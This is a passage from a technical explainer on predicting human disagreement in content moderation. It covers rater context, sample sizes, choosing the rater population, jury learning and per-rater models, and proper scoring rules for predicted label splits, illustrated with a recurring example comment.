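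Across all 50 comments, however, context lowered ambiguity but raised average disagreement by 3.5%, though this increase was not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that clarifying what a comment meant may have exposed new disagreement over what counts as toxic. They also simulated giving each of the most uncertain comments the remedy it seemed to need. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

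A site should therefore look at how the split changes, as well as whether it shrinks. If 40% of raters object to a comment without context and 90% object once they see the conversation, the first figure mostly reflected missing information. If the share stays at 40%, the missing conversation did not cause the disagreement, though another missing fact might have.

Guidelines need more care because they can make raters agree without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether raters had misunderstood the question, the site should explain the terms without telling raters which answer to give. For the bike-lock comment, it could say "Judge what the comment implies as well as what it states" and let raters decide whether the implication is demeaning.

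### Asking for reasons

Raters' reasons can show that they were answering different questions. The clearest evidence comes from research on whether one sentence follows from another, where raters often explain their choices. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that raters often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different parts of the content. In about 13% of cases, raters who chose the same label had understood the text differently, so agreement can also hide a misunderstanding. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who reason in the same way usually choose the same label.

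Letting raters choose more than one label also helps. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this, and 83% of responses still contained only one. Most raters had a clear view, so much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individual uncertainty.

*ToxiREX* (2026) applies a similar check to toxic comments. Three expert raters described what each comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it accused them of bad behaviour. They then reviewed one another's answers and sorted their disagreements by cause. Some disagreements came from errors, but in others both answers were correct. For example, one rater summarised a comment on Turkish politics as being about harm to Muslim Turks, and another summarised it as criticism of President Erdoğan.

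Before the review, the raters gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted answers that were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were "subjective", meaning raters kept their own reading but recognised the others as valid. For up to 9% of comments per question, they could not explain the disagreement in any of these ways, usually because one rater rejected another's reading outright.

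The check covered only 47 English comments, all of which the raters had already agreed were potentially toxic, so the figures are weak evidence about disputes over whether a comment is toxic at all. Raters who see their colleagues' answers may also conform to them. It is safer to have raters review their own answers before showing them other people's reasons.

Highlighted words are an easier-to-collect substitute for written reasons. In HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters highlighted much the same words whether or not they chose the same label. The average overlap was 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same one. But highlights cannot show why the same words seemed hateful to one person and only offensive to another.

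*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) combines these checks in a practical way. The researchers sent 220 texts with large disagreements back to the original raters, mixed in 30 others as controls, and interviewed the raters afterwards.

Suppose a site runs all three checks on the bike-lock comment. One of the four objectors had misclicked and withdraws the label, leaving three. The site then shows everyone the writer's earlier comments, and one rater who had passed the comment now objects. When the site asks for reasons, the four objectors say that hinting at theft demeans refugees, while the other six say that the rule allows tasteless jokes. The result is still 4 of 10, but it now reflects the considered views of people with the same facts.

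### How often moderators disagree

Experienced moderators also disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study of a popular Reddit community in which moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. On comments that two moderators had judged, their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.46.

Alipour and colleagues found that 13.5% of the Reddit actions they studied were disputed, but in 87% of disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human acted last. Of those, 93% consisted of a bot's removal followed directly by a human's approval. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren".

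It is harder to tell how often humans contradict one another. Only 7.8% of disputed sequences began and ended with a human, yet 54% of the actions in disputed cases belonged to cases with no bot involved. Both figures can be right only if disputes among humans averaged more than 27 actions each, which seems unlikely, so neither is a safe estimate of disagreement among humans.

Moderators' recorded reasons suggest that missing information contributes to disputes. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, and whether someone is trolling depends on intentions that moderators have to guess. Rules on formatting, which need little interpretation, caused few disputes. However, only about one comment in six had a usable reason.

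Inexperience may also explain some conflicting decisions. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who reversed the first decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But senior moderators may also find it easier to impose their own views, and the last decision counts as correct in the logs.

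The comment's text also predicted the final decision less well when humans had disagreed than when a human decision went undisputed, and better when humans had overruled bots. So a "disputed" flag mixes obvious software mistakes with close calls. To measure how often its moderators disagree, a site should give a random sample of cases to a second moderator who cannot see the first decision.

### How many raters a split needs

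Even if every rater is careful and informed, ten people may not represent everyone whose views the site wants to describe. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*), where *s* is the true share of people who would object and *n* is the number of randomly drawn raters. The table shows the standard error for a true share of 0.4 and the range of true shares that would be plausible if 40% of the raters objected.

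| Raters | Standard error | Plausible true share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 12% to 77% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 31% to 50% |

With only ten raters, a site cannot tell whether most readers would object to the bike-lock comment. It should report that "4 of 10 raters objected." It should not claim that "40% of readers would object" unless it has other evidence, such as a well-tested model. To estimate the share of readers who would object to within about 10 percentage points, it would need roughly 92 raters. To estimate it to within 5 points, it would need roughly 369.

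The number of ratings per item varies widely between datasets. According to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), DICES-990, a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, has 123 ratings per item. Most comments in the Kumar dataset of toxicity ratings have about five. With 123 raters, the standard error for a 40% share is 0.04, which is small enough to estimate the share for a single conversation. With five, a site can estimate how contested a whole category of comments is, because the errors on individual comments largely average out. Those errors still set a noise floor for scoring predictions.

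Ten raters can support a weaker claim, that people really disagree about the comment. If only 5% of potential raters would object, four or more objections out of ten would occur about once in a thousand tries. Flips weaken this evidence. If everyone's primary label were "does not violate" but each answer had a 17.6% chance of being a flip, four or more of the ten would object about 8% of the time. Asking the same ten people again would help rule out that explanation, but only more people can show whether the ten were typical, and they have to come from the right population because social groups can differ.

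### What one round of labels cannot show

Most datasets contain one label per rater for each item, so very different situations can produce the same 40%.

| What lies behind the split | Share who object in one round | Raters who would contradict themselves if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 40% firmly object and 60% firmly do not | 40% | 0% |
| 35% have "violates" as their primary label, and 17.6% of answers are flips | 40% | 29% |
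| Every rater is torn and objects 40% of the time | 40% | 48% |
| 40% wrongly assume a fact that makes them object | 40% | 0% |

One answer from each of a thousand raters would not be enough to tell these situations apart. Asking the same raters again separates the first three, but the first and fourth still look identical until someone gives the raters the missing fact.

If each rater labels many comments, a site can use one round of labels to see who is generally strict or lenient. It cannot tell whether a strict label on one comment reflects the rater's view of that comment or a moment's inattention. Statistical models of rating have the same limit. Chew and colleagues' model includes separate terms for a rater's own reading of an item and for momentary noise, but it cannot estimate them separately when each rater labels each item only once.

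### What the system should report

A site can run these checks on a sample of comments and use the results to decide how its model should respond to similar ones. Suppose someone comments "Send them all home", and the system is not given the article it appeared under.

| Situation | Suitable output |
|---|---|
| Someone can supply the missing fact | "Who does 'them' refer to? Please provide the article." |
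| Nobody can supply it | "If 'them' means tourists stranded by a strike, this does not violate the rule. If it means refugees, about 70% of readers would say it does." |
| Raters have the facts and still divide, as with the bike-lock comment | "About 40% of readers would say this violates the rule, because it hints that refugees steal." |
| The objectors withdrew their labels on a second look | "Does not violate." |
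| The site has only one round of labels | "4 of 10 raters objected. Their reasons are unknown." |

The percentages in the second and third rows must come from either enough raters or a model that has predicted other splits accurately. If the model does not recognise a slang word, it should flag the word and send the comment to a person instead of giving a percentage.

For a new comment, the model has to predict the cause of disagreement as well as the disagreement itself, because nobody has asked raters about it. It may attribute the disagreement to values because similar comments divided people that way, and miss a fact that would settle this case. A moderator who knows the thread should be able to correct both the stated cause and the decision.

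## Choosing whose judgments to predict

Every split describes a particular group of people, the rater population. "40% would say it violates the rule" is incomplete unless the site names that group. Even careful raters with all the facts will produce a misleading figure if they come from the wrong group.

Suppose 20% of the local news site's readers came to the country as refugees, and 80% of them would object to the bike-lock comment, compared with 30% of other readers. The share of all readers who would object is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 16% + 24% = 40%. Most of the refugees think the comment breaks the rule and most other readers think it doesn't, but the pooled figure can't show this difference because it would also be 40% if 40% of each group objected.

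The mix of raters also affects the result. If former refugees were only 5% of the raters, 32.5% of raters would object (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30%), even if nobody's judgment changed. A site that knows the real size of each group can correct this by measuring the share of each group that objects and weighting it by the group's size. But the site needs raters from every group. Three raters drawn at random from the readers would include no former refugees about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and ten would include none about 11% of the time.

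### The candidates

| Population | What its split can tell the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | How people who do paid online tasks judge the comment | They may be unlike the site's readers |
| The site's users | How the audience would react | Large groups outvote small ones |
| The site's moderators | How the rule works in practice | There are few of them, and the site chose and trained them |
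| People the post targets | Whether those affected find it demeaning | They are hard to recruit and may disagree |
| The country's public | What wider society accepts | Many have never used the site, and some may be prejudiced against the target |

Developers often use crowd workers because they are easy to hire. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) describes recruiting 117 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk without controlling for politics. Of these, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. For the main study, the researchers had to reserve at least six places per comment for each political group.

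Whose judgments to predict depends on the question. Trained moderators are the natural choice for judging whether a comment breaks a detailed written rule. Users are better placed to say whether it would drive them out of a discussion. There is a good case for asking refugees whether a comment demeans refugees. They may recognise insults that others miss, and they would also be the most affected, as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong*.

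But a targeted group shouldn't always have the final say. If it did, politicians could decide which criticism of politicians stays up. Fleisig and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply to posts that set two groups against each other.

Asking a group what it thinks is better than asking easily recruited raters to guess. Weerasooriya and colleagues had raters judge 2,310 comments on political news videos, both for themselves and on behalf of people with other political affiliations. The raters predicted other groups' reactions badly, Republicans worst of all. Even Democrats and independents, the two groups whose own judgments were closest, had an agreement score (kappa) of only 0.43.

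### How much the choice changes the answer

Experts and ordinary raters can judge the same material very differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing those who seemed careless. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%.

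These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may notice policy breaches that ordinary users don't know or care about. The disagreement rate would probably be lower for everyday conversations, because people wrote these to provoke the chatbot. Still, a developer that replaced its experts with a crowd majority would have judged the chatbot much safer.

The DICES data also show how hard it is to compare small groups. After the exclusions, each racial or ethnic group had between 13 and 25 raters. If 40% of such a group objected to a conversation, the standard error would be 10 to 14 percentage points. Even the answer to which group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement, but White raters had the largest majorities. (DICES-990, which has raters in both the US and India, has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation,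 not the 123 that *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives.)

Raters' beliefs can predict their judgments better than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Race accounts for only about 1%, with Black raters scoring the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white raters at 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

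How strict a rater is can depend on the kind of post. Sap and colleagues also had 173 people rate 571 posts, some of them in African American English. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, although in the 15-post study they had been more lenient towards anti-Black posts. The associations were weak, but they suggest that a site can't correct for a rater's politics by adding a fixed amount to their ratings or subtracting one. Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found African American English, unlike in the research that Röttger and colleagues cite.

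A tool reflects some population's judgments even if nobody chose that population. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

### When the targeted group disagrees

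Members of a targeted group are often a small part of the rater pool, so Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict their ratings separately. One model identifies the groups a comment might harm. Another predicts how individual raters from those groups would score the comment, from 0 ("not at all offensive") to 4 ("very offensive").

The system's average error in predicting a targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that didn't use information about who the raters were. So a system can partly recover the targeted group's view, but these figures don't measure how often the majority outvotes that group.

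Identifying the group a comment targets is difficult. In a check of 100 comments, the system identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. The bike-lock comment never mentions refugees, so the system would probably miss that they are the target, though a person reading the comment under the news story would easily recognize it.

Members of a targeted group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. Its 21 raters came from these communities, and each judged 100 posts containing a slur used against their own community. Agreement was low for all three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, averaged 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

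Those averages include difficult questions about context and types of reclamation. But raters also disagreed on the practical question of whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, with alpha between 0.17 and 0.20 when they assumed the author belonged to the community.

Some of this disagreement was about what a post meant rather than about values. One rater thought a post about a "lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another found it nonsensical. The raters came from networks for people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. The study is too small to show how any community divides, but it is enough to reject the idea that one or two members can speak for everyone.

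The raters' answers also depended on who they assumed had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for identity attacks with the share of raters who would report each post. For posts containing the n-word, the score was much closer to that share when raters assumed the author was not Black (an average gap of 0.14) than when they assumed the author was Black (0.42).

### Predicting each rater separately

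A site can't convene a new panel for every comment, so it needs a model that can predict the judgments of different populations. A model trained only on pooled splits can't do this, because pooling removes the record of who gave which label. The alternative is to keep each rater's labels separate.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, predicted individual raters' labels using one shared language model with a small output layer for each rater. The shared model turns a comment into 768 numbers that represent its content, and each rater's layer uses those numbers to predict that person's label. Training on a comment adjusts the shared model and only the layers of the raters who labelled it.

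One of their datasets contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech. Eighteen people did the labelling, but only about three labelled each post. The trained model can predict how all 18 would label any post. If it predicts "hate" for seven of them, the predicted share of "hate" labels for this group is 7/18, or 39%.

Separate layers also avoid contradictory training labels, which can arise when strict raters judge one post and lenient raters judge another with the same insult. Davani and colleagues tested their method on hate speech and six emotions, and it predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement between the layers also matched disagreement between the raters more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

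However, the Gab raters had labelled an average of 4,807 posts each, while crowd workers often label far fewer. In the Kumar dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments, and most rated about 20, so a model has very little evidence about each person.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, handled this by treating raters like the customers of a film service. A recommender system predicts whether someone will like a film from their past ratings and from the tastes of similar people. Jury learning predicts someone's toxicity rating in much the same way, and then lets a site choose whose predicted ratings count:

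1. The model combines information about the comment, the individual rater and the groups to which the rater belongs, and predicts a rating from 0 to 4 for every person in the dataset.
2. The site chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. It can also change the make-up with the topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.
3. The software draws 100 juries at random that fit this description.
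4. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the result of the median jury. An average of at least 1 ("slightly toxic") counts as toxic.

In a test on 5,000 new comments, a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. A version of the jury model that knew only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, and the full version had an error of 0.61. The improvement was largest for people whose ratings the standard model had predicted poorly. For Black raters the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian raters from 0.83 to 0.62.

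The jury's make-up can decide the outcome. The table applies a 50% threshold to the bike-lock comment, using the 80% and 30% shares from above.

| Former refugees on a jury of 12 | Expected share who object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | Leave up |
| 4 | 47% | Leave up |
| 5 | 51% | Remove |
| 6 | 55% | Remove |

Two seats roughly match former refugees' share of the readers, and giving them a fifth seat changes the decision. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its decision. They call the result a counterfactual jury.

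The share of juries that reach a verdict is different from the share of people who agree with it. If 40% of a population would object to a comment, only about 16% of randomly drawn 12-person juries would have a majority who object. A system that reported "16% of juries would remove this" could make objectors seem much rarer than they are. To report a split, a site should count the predicted answers of individuals, not jury verdicts.

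Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of them. On average, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave more seats to groups targeted by the sample comments.

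The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose outcome changed, and 37.2% of the time on the rest. Choosing a different population may not explain all of the changes. The jury model also predicts individuals better than the standard model, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. The experiment did not show that the new decisions were better.

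### Why demographic traits are not enough

Inferring a person's opinion from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. If 80% of former refugees object to the bike-lock comment, a model that gave every former refugee the same answer would turn an 80–20 split into 100–0.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic traits improve predictions for raters whose past labels a model already has. They gave each of 5,002 raters from the Kumar dataset a separate output layer, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added layers shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned raters to groups of the same sizes.

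| Raters | Past labels only | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The scores are macro F1, which measures accuracy out of 100 and gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. Real groups did no better than random ones, and the other three traits made no significant difference either.

Jury learning, where group information reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, may have reached a different result because it used a different baseline. Gordon and colleagues compared predictions that used group information with predictions that used nothing about the rater, while Orlikowski and colleagues compared them with predictions that used the rater's past labels. Knowing someone's gender helps a little in predicting how they will judge a comment, but their past labels probably contain that information already. Orlikowski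 and colleagues did not test race or politics, and they expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups.

Results from Fleisig and colleagues suggest also asking people about their views. Fleisig and colleagues used the Kumar dataset too, but described each rater to the model in words instead of using past labels. The average error was 0.88 with the text of the comment alone, and adding only the rater's race did not change it. Adding either a full set of demographic traits or a short survey about the rater's experience of online content reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Three facts were enough to match the full demographic set: the rater's race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem.

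Detailed profiles can identify raters, and questions about sexuality or religion can put some people at risk. A site can ask for fewer sensitive details if answers to other survey questions predict judgments equally well. But it will still need to know who belongs to a group to report how that group's judgments split.

### Grouping raters by how they judge

A site can also group raters using only their labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the posts both had labelled, corrected for chance. They then used a standard clustering method to group raters who agreed with one another, usually into three groups. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, they split 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. A model then learned a separate output for each group, which gives it more examples per output than one output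 per rater would.

The researchers tested 40 datasets in 18 languages. For hate speech, the average macro F1 was 73.9 for a model with a separate output for each group of raters and 61.2 for one trained on majority labels. Clustering the raters explains only part of this gain. Seven of the 13 hate-speech datasets allowed no separate test of clustering, sometimes because they had no more raters than labels per post. In the other six, the same kind of model averaged 72.1 with clusters and 71.5 with individual raters, and clusters scored higher in only three. The main advantage of clustering over modelling each rater may therefore be that it requires less computation.

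Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority labels, so their results show that keeping raters' views separate can help predict the majority, but they don't show that the clusters represent minority views accurately. Clustering can reveal a divide that nobody thought to ask about, but someone then has to find out who is on each side. A site might learn that a third of its raters consistently object to jokes like the bike-lock comment without learning whether those people are refugees, regular readers or workers who misunderstood the instructions.

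### Who chooses the population

Whoever chooses the population can often choose the result, as the fifth seat on the bike-lock jury shows. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that jury learning allows this. Someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and a jury of racists would produce a racist model.

Majority voting has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The raters behind Gordon and colleagues' standard model were 74% white, and everyone who used that model accepted this jury, knowingly or not. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try alternatives. They compare this to a lawyer's right to object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons.

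The site should choose the population for a type of content before it looks at individual comments, and involve the people affected. Publishing the choice is not enough if the site made it after seeing the results. The site should also test whether other reasonable choices would lead to different decisions. If readers, moderators and former refugees would all leave a comment up, the choice hardly matters. When the choice changes the decision, as it does for the bike-lock comment, a moderator should know that.

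Predicting people's judgments also doesn't replace consulting them. A model can predict what former refugees would probably say about a comment without any of them having any influence on the rules. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this tokenism and suggest using predictions to find the comments where a site most needs to hear from a particular community.

For the bike-lock comment, the site could report, "About 40% of our readers would say this violates the rule, including about 80% of those who came here as refugees and 30% of the rest." To estimate each group's percentage to within 10 points, it would need judgments from about 62 former refugees and 81 other readers, or a model it had tested on each group separately.

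## Scoring a predicted split

If a site wants to report that "about 40% of our readers would object" without asking them each time, it has to check how closely its model's predictions match what people say. The usual check is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's top answer matches the majority label. One model might predict that 40% of readers will object to the bike-lock comment, and another that 2% will. Both models' top answer is "does not violate", so both count as correct.

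Real models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in how well they predict splits. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, five raters graded each of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram as mild, moderate or severe. Two of the models tested had almost the same macro F1 against the majority labels, 0.690 and 0.696. But the average squared distance between the predicted splits and the raters' splits was 0.271 for one model and 0.155 for the other.

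Accuracy on questions that people agree about is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts their splits. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election. The medium-sized and largest models both had an F1 score of 0.95 on whether a post was political, which raters mostly agreed about. Raters were more divided on whether a post was intolerant, and the largest model predicted their splits less accurately there, with a squared distance of 0.31 compared with 0.17 for the medium-sized model.

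Scoring against majority labels can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose everyone objects to one comment, and 40% of people object to each of two others. A system that always answers "violates" agrees with 60% of people on average, and one that always answers "does not violate" agrees with 40%. But the first system matches the majority label of a large panel on one comment, while the second matches it on two. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proves that such reversals can happen and recommends scoring a system against one rater at a time, then averaging the scores. It makes an exception for questions that have a correct answer and on which every mistake does equal harm. If evidence can settle whether the council gives refugees free cars, the site should score the system against the evidence.

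### Why the usual calibration error misleads

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose people split 40–60 on each of 100 comments, and a model predicts that split correctly. Its confidence is 60%, but its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.4. The model could reduce this to zero only by reporting 100% confidence.

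*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this with about 1,500 sentence pairs that had divided earlier raters. For each pair, a hundred people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A hypothetical model that copied their splits exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model.

Temperature scaling, a standard repair, divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. It cut the ordinary model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's predictions and the raters' splits fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Very bad predictions became less common, and so did almost perfect ones.

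The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. For the main method in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased the distance from raters' splits from 0.490 to 0.528. It is better to calibrate against all the raters' labels instead of the vote, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) does.

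### Four ways to measure distance

Suppose the ten raters grade how demeaning the bike-lock comment is. Six choose "not at all", three "somewhat" and one "very", a split of 60–30–10. Model A predicts 40–50–10 and model B predicts 40–30–30. Both underestimate "not at all" by 20 percentage points, but A adds those points to "somewhat" and B adds them to "very".

| Score (lower is better) | Calculation | Perfect match | Model A | Model B |
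|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | Sum of the squared differences | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Log score | −Σ (observed share × log of predicted share) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Wasserstein distance | Share moved × number of steps moved | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences without halving, so it is 0.40 for both models. Total variation is easy to explain to a moderator, because 0.20 means that 20% of the predicted answers are in the wrong category. The Brier score penalises one large error more than several small ones. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls it the "soft" Brier score when the forecast is compared with a split, since the original compares it with a single outcome.

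Only the Wasserstein distance uses the order of the labels. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into another. Model B's error is twice Model A's on this measure because "very" is two steps from "not at all", while "somewhat" is one. The log score also penalises B slightly more than A, but because B gives the extra 20 points to "very", which only one rater chose, while A gives them to "somewhat", which three chose.

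The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that someone chose. Researchers avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but the choice of number can then largely determine the score. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 15 most likely words. This left GPT-4o-mini with a zero for at least one label on 97% of comments, so its log score mostly reflected the substituted number.

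### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true share

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probabilities. The Brier score has this property. Let *p* be the true share of people who would say "violates" and *q* the share the model states. Choose one person at random. If that person says "violates", the model's score is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise it is *q*². The expected score is

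*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on how divided people are, so the model cannot change it. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when the model predicts the true share and positive otherwise.

For the bike-lock comment, *p* is 0.4 and the unavoidable part is 0.24.

| What the model states | Expected Brier score |
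|---|---|
| 40% would say "violates" | 0.24 + 0 = 0.24 |
| 50% would say "violates" | 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 |
| "Does not violate" (0%) | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 |
| "Violates" (100%) | 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 |

The correct majority verdict therefore scores much worse than the true share. (Adding up the squared errors for both labels, as in the earlier table, doubles the figures.) The log score is also proper.

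Absolute distance doesn't have this property when predictions are compared with individual raters. Its expected value for the bike-lock comment is 0.4 × (1 − *q*) + 0.6 × *q*, or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 0, where it is 0.40, compared with 0.48 at the true share. A model trained or selected on this score would learn to return single verdicts. Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper scoring rule, but it rewards the true share only when predictions are compared with the whole population's split or something close to it.

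Small panels cause the same problem. If 10% of people would object to a comment, five random raters will include no objector 59% of the time. Across panels of five, a model that predicts 0% has an average absolute error of 10 points, while one that predicts the correct 10% has an average error of about 12. Absolute distance therefore rewards a model for predicting that no one will object when a small minority would. The Wasserstein distance has the same weakness because it equals total variation when there are two labels.

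### The noise floor

Even a perfect forecast will not match the answers of ten people exactly. If *n* randomly chosen raters judge each comment, the expected squared distance between the true share *p* and the share among the raters is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is the noise floor. For the bike-lock comment, it is 0.048 with five raters, 0.024 with ten and 0.0024 with a hundred. A a forecast error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to this, so with five raters most of the model's score is noise.

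*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* estimates a floor of 0.069 for its Instagram comments, where the best model scored 0.136. The floor is probably higher, because the estimate treats each comment's five labels as the true split, and a sample of five people tends to show less disagreement than the population it came from. The usual correction, dividing by four instead of five, raises the floor to about 0.086, which leaves less room for improvement. A model that reads only the text may not be able to reach even this floor.

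A site can use the same correction to estimate how far its model's predictions are from the true shares. If a share *s* of *n* raters objected to a comment, the site subtracts *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) from the squared error for that comment. The result means little for a single comment and can be negative, so the site averages it over thousands of comments.

Floors also matter when comparing groups. On a dataset of ironic posts, a model in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* had a squared distance of 0.205 from men's splits and 0.244 from women's. The paper warns that part of such a gap can come from one group having fewer labels per item or more varied opinions. The local news site would have the same problem if it compared its model's scores for a few former refugees with its scores for many other readers.

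### Testing on raters the model has not seen

The site can hide one rater's label for each comment during training and score the model against that label instead of comparing splits. With a proper score, predicting the true share still gives the best average result, even though each test uses only one label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* used this method to check whether models trained on splits did better only because they were also tested on splits, and their small advantage remained.

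If the site has more labels, it can score the model against each rater separately and average the results, as Resnick and colleagues advise. If the model predicts 40% for the bike-lock comment, its score is 0.36 against each of the four objectors and 0.16 against each of the other six. The average is 0.24, which matches the formula.

If a test hides some of a rater's labels but the model was trained on that rater's other labels, the test measures how well the model predicts raters who are already in its training data. A site that wants to describe all its readers should also test on readers who contributed nothing to that data.

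To make scores easier to interpret, Resnick and colleagues also propose reporting a model's rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined answers would predict another rater's answer as well as the model does. For example, a rater equivalence of 1.96 means the model does about as well as a panel with two raters for 96% of items and one for the rest.

This measure can overrate a model if researchers combine the human answers badly. Suppose they treat one rater's answer to the bike-lock comment as a forecast of 0% or 100%. Its expected Brier score against another rater is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. Resnick and colleagues therefore use the rest of the dataset to estimate how other people usually answer when one rater objects.

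### Matching splits and finding contested comments

A model can have a low average error without identifying which comments divide people. Suppose 10% of people would object to each of 80 comments and 40% would object to each of 20 others, for an average of 16%. The table compares three models by their Brier score against one random rater and by AUROC, the chance that a model predicts more disagreement for a random contested comment than for a random uncontested one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

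| What the model predicts | Average error | Brier score | AUROC for contested comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for the 80, 40% for the 20 | 0 points | 0.120 | 1.0 |
| 16% for every comment | 9.6 points | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 30% for the 80, 60% for the 20 | 20 points | 0.160 | 1.0 |

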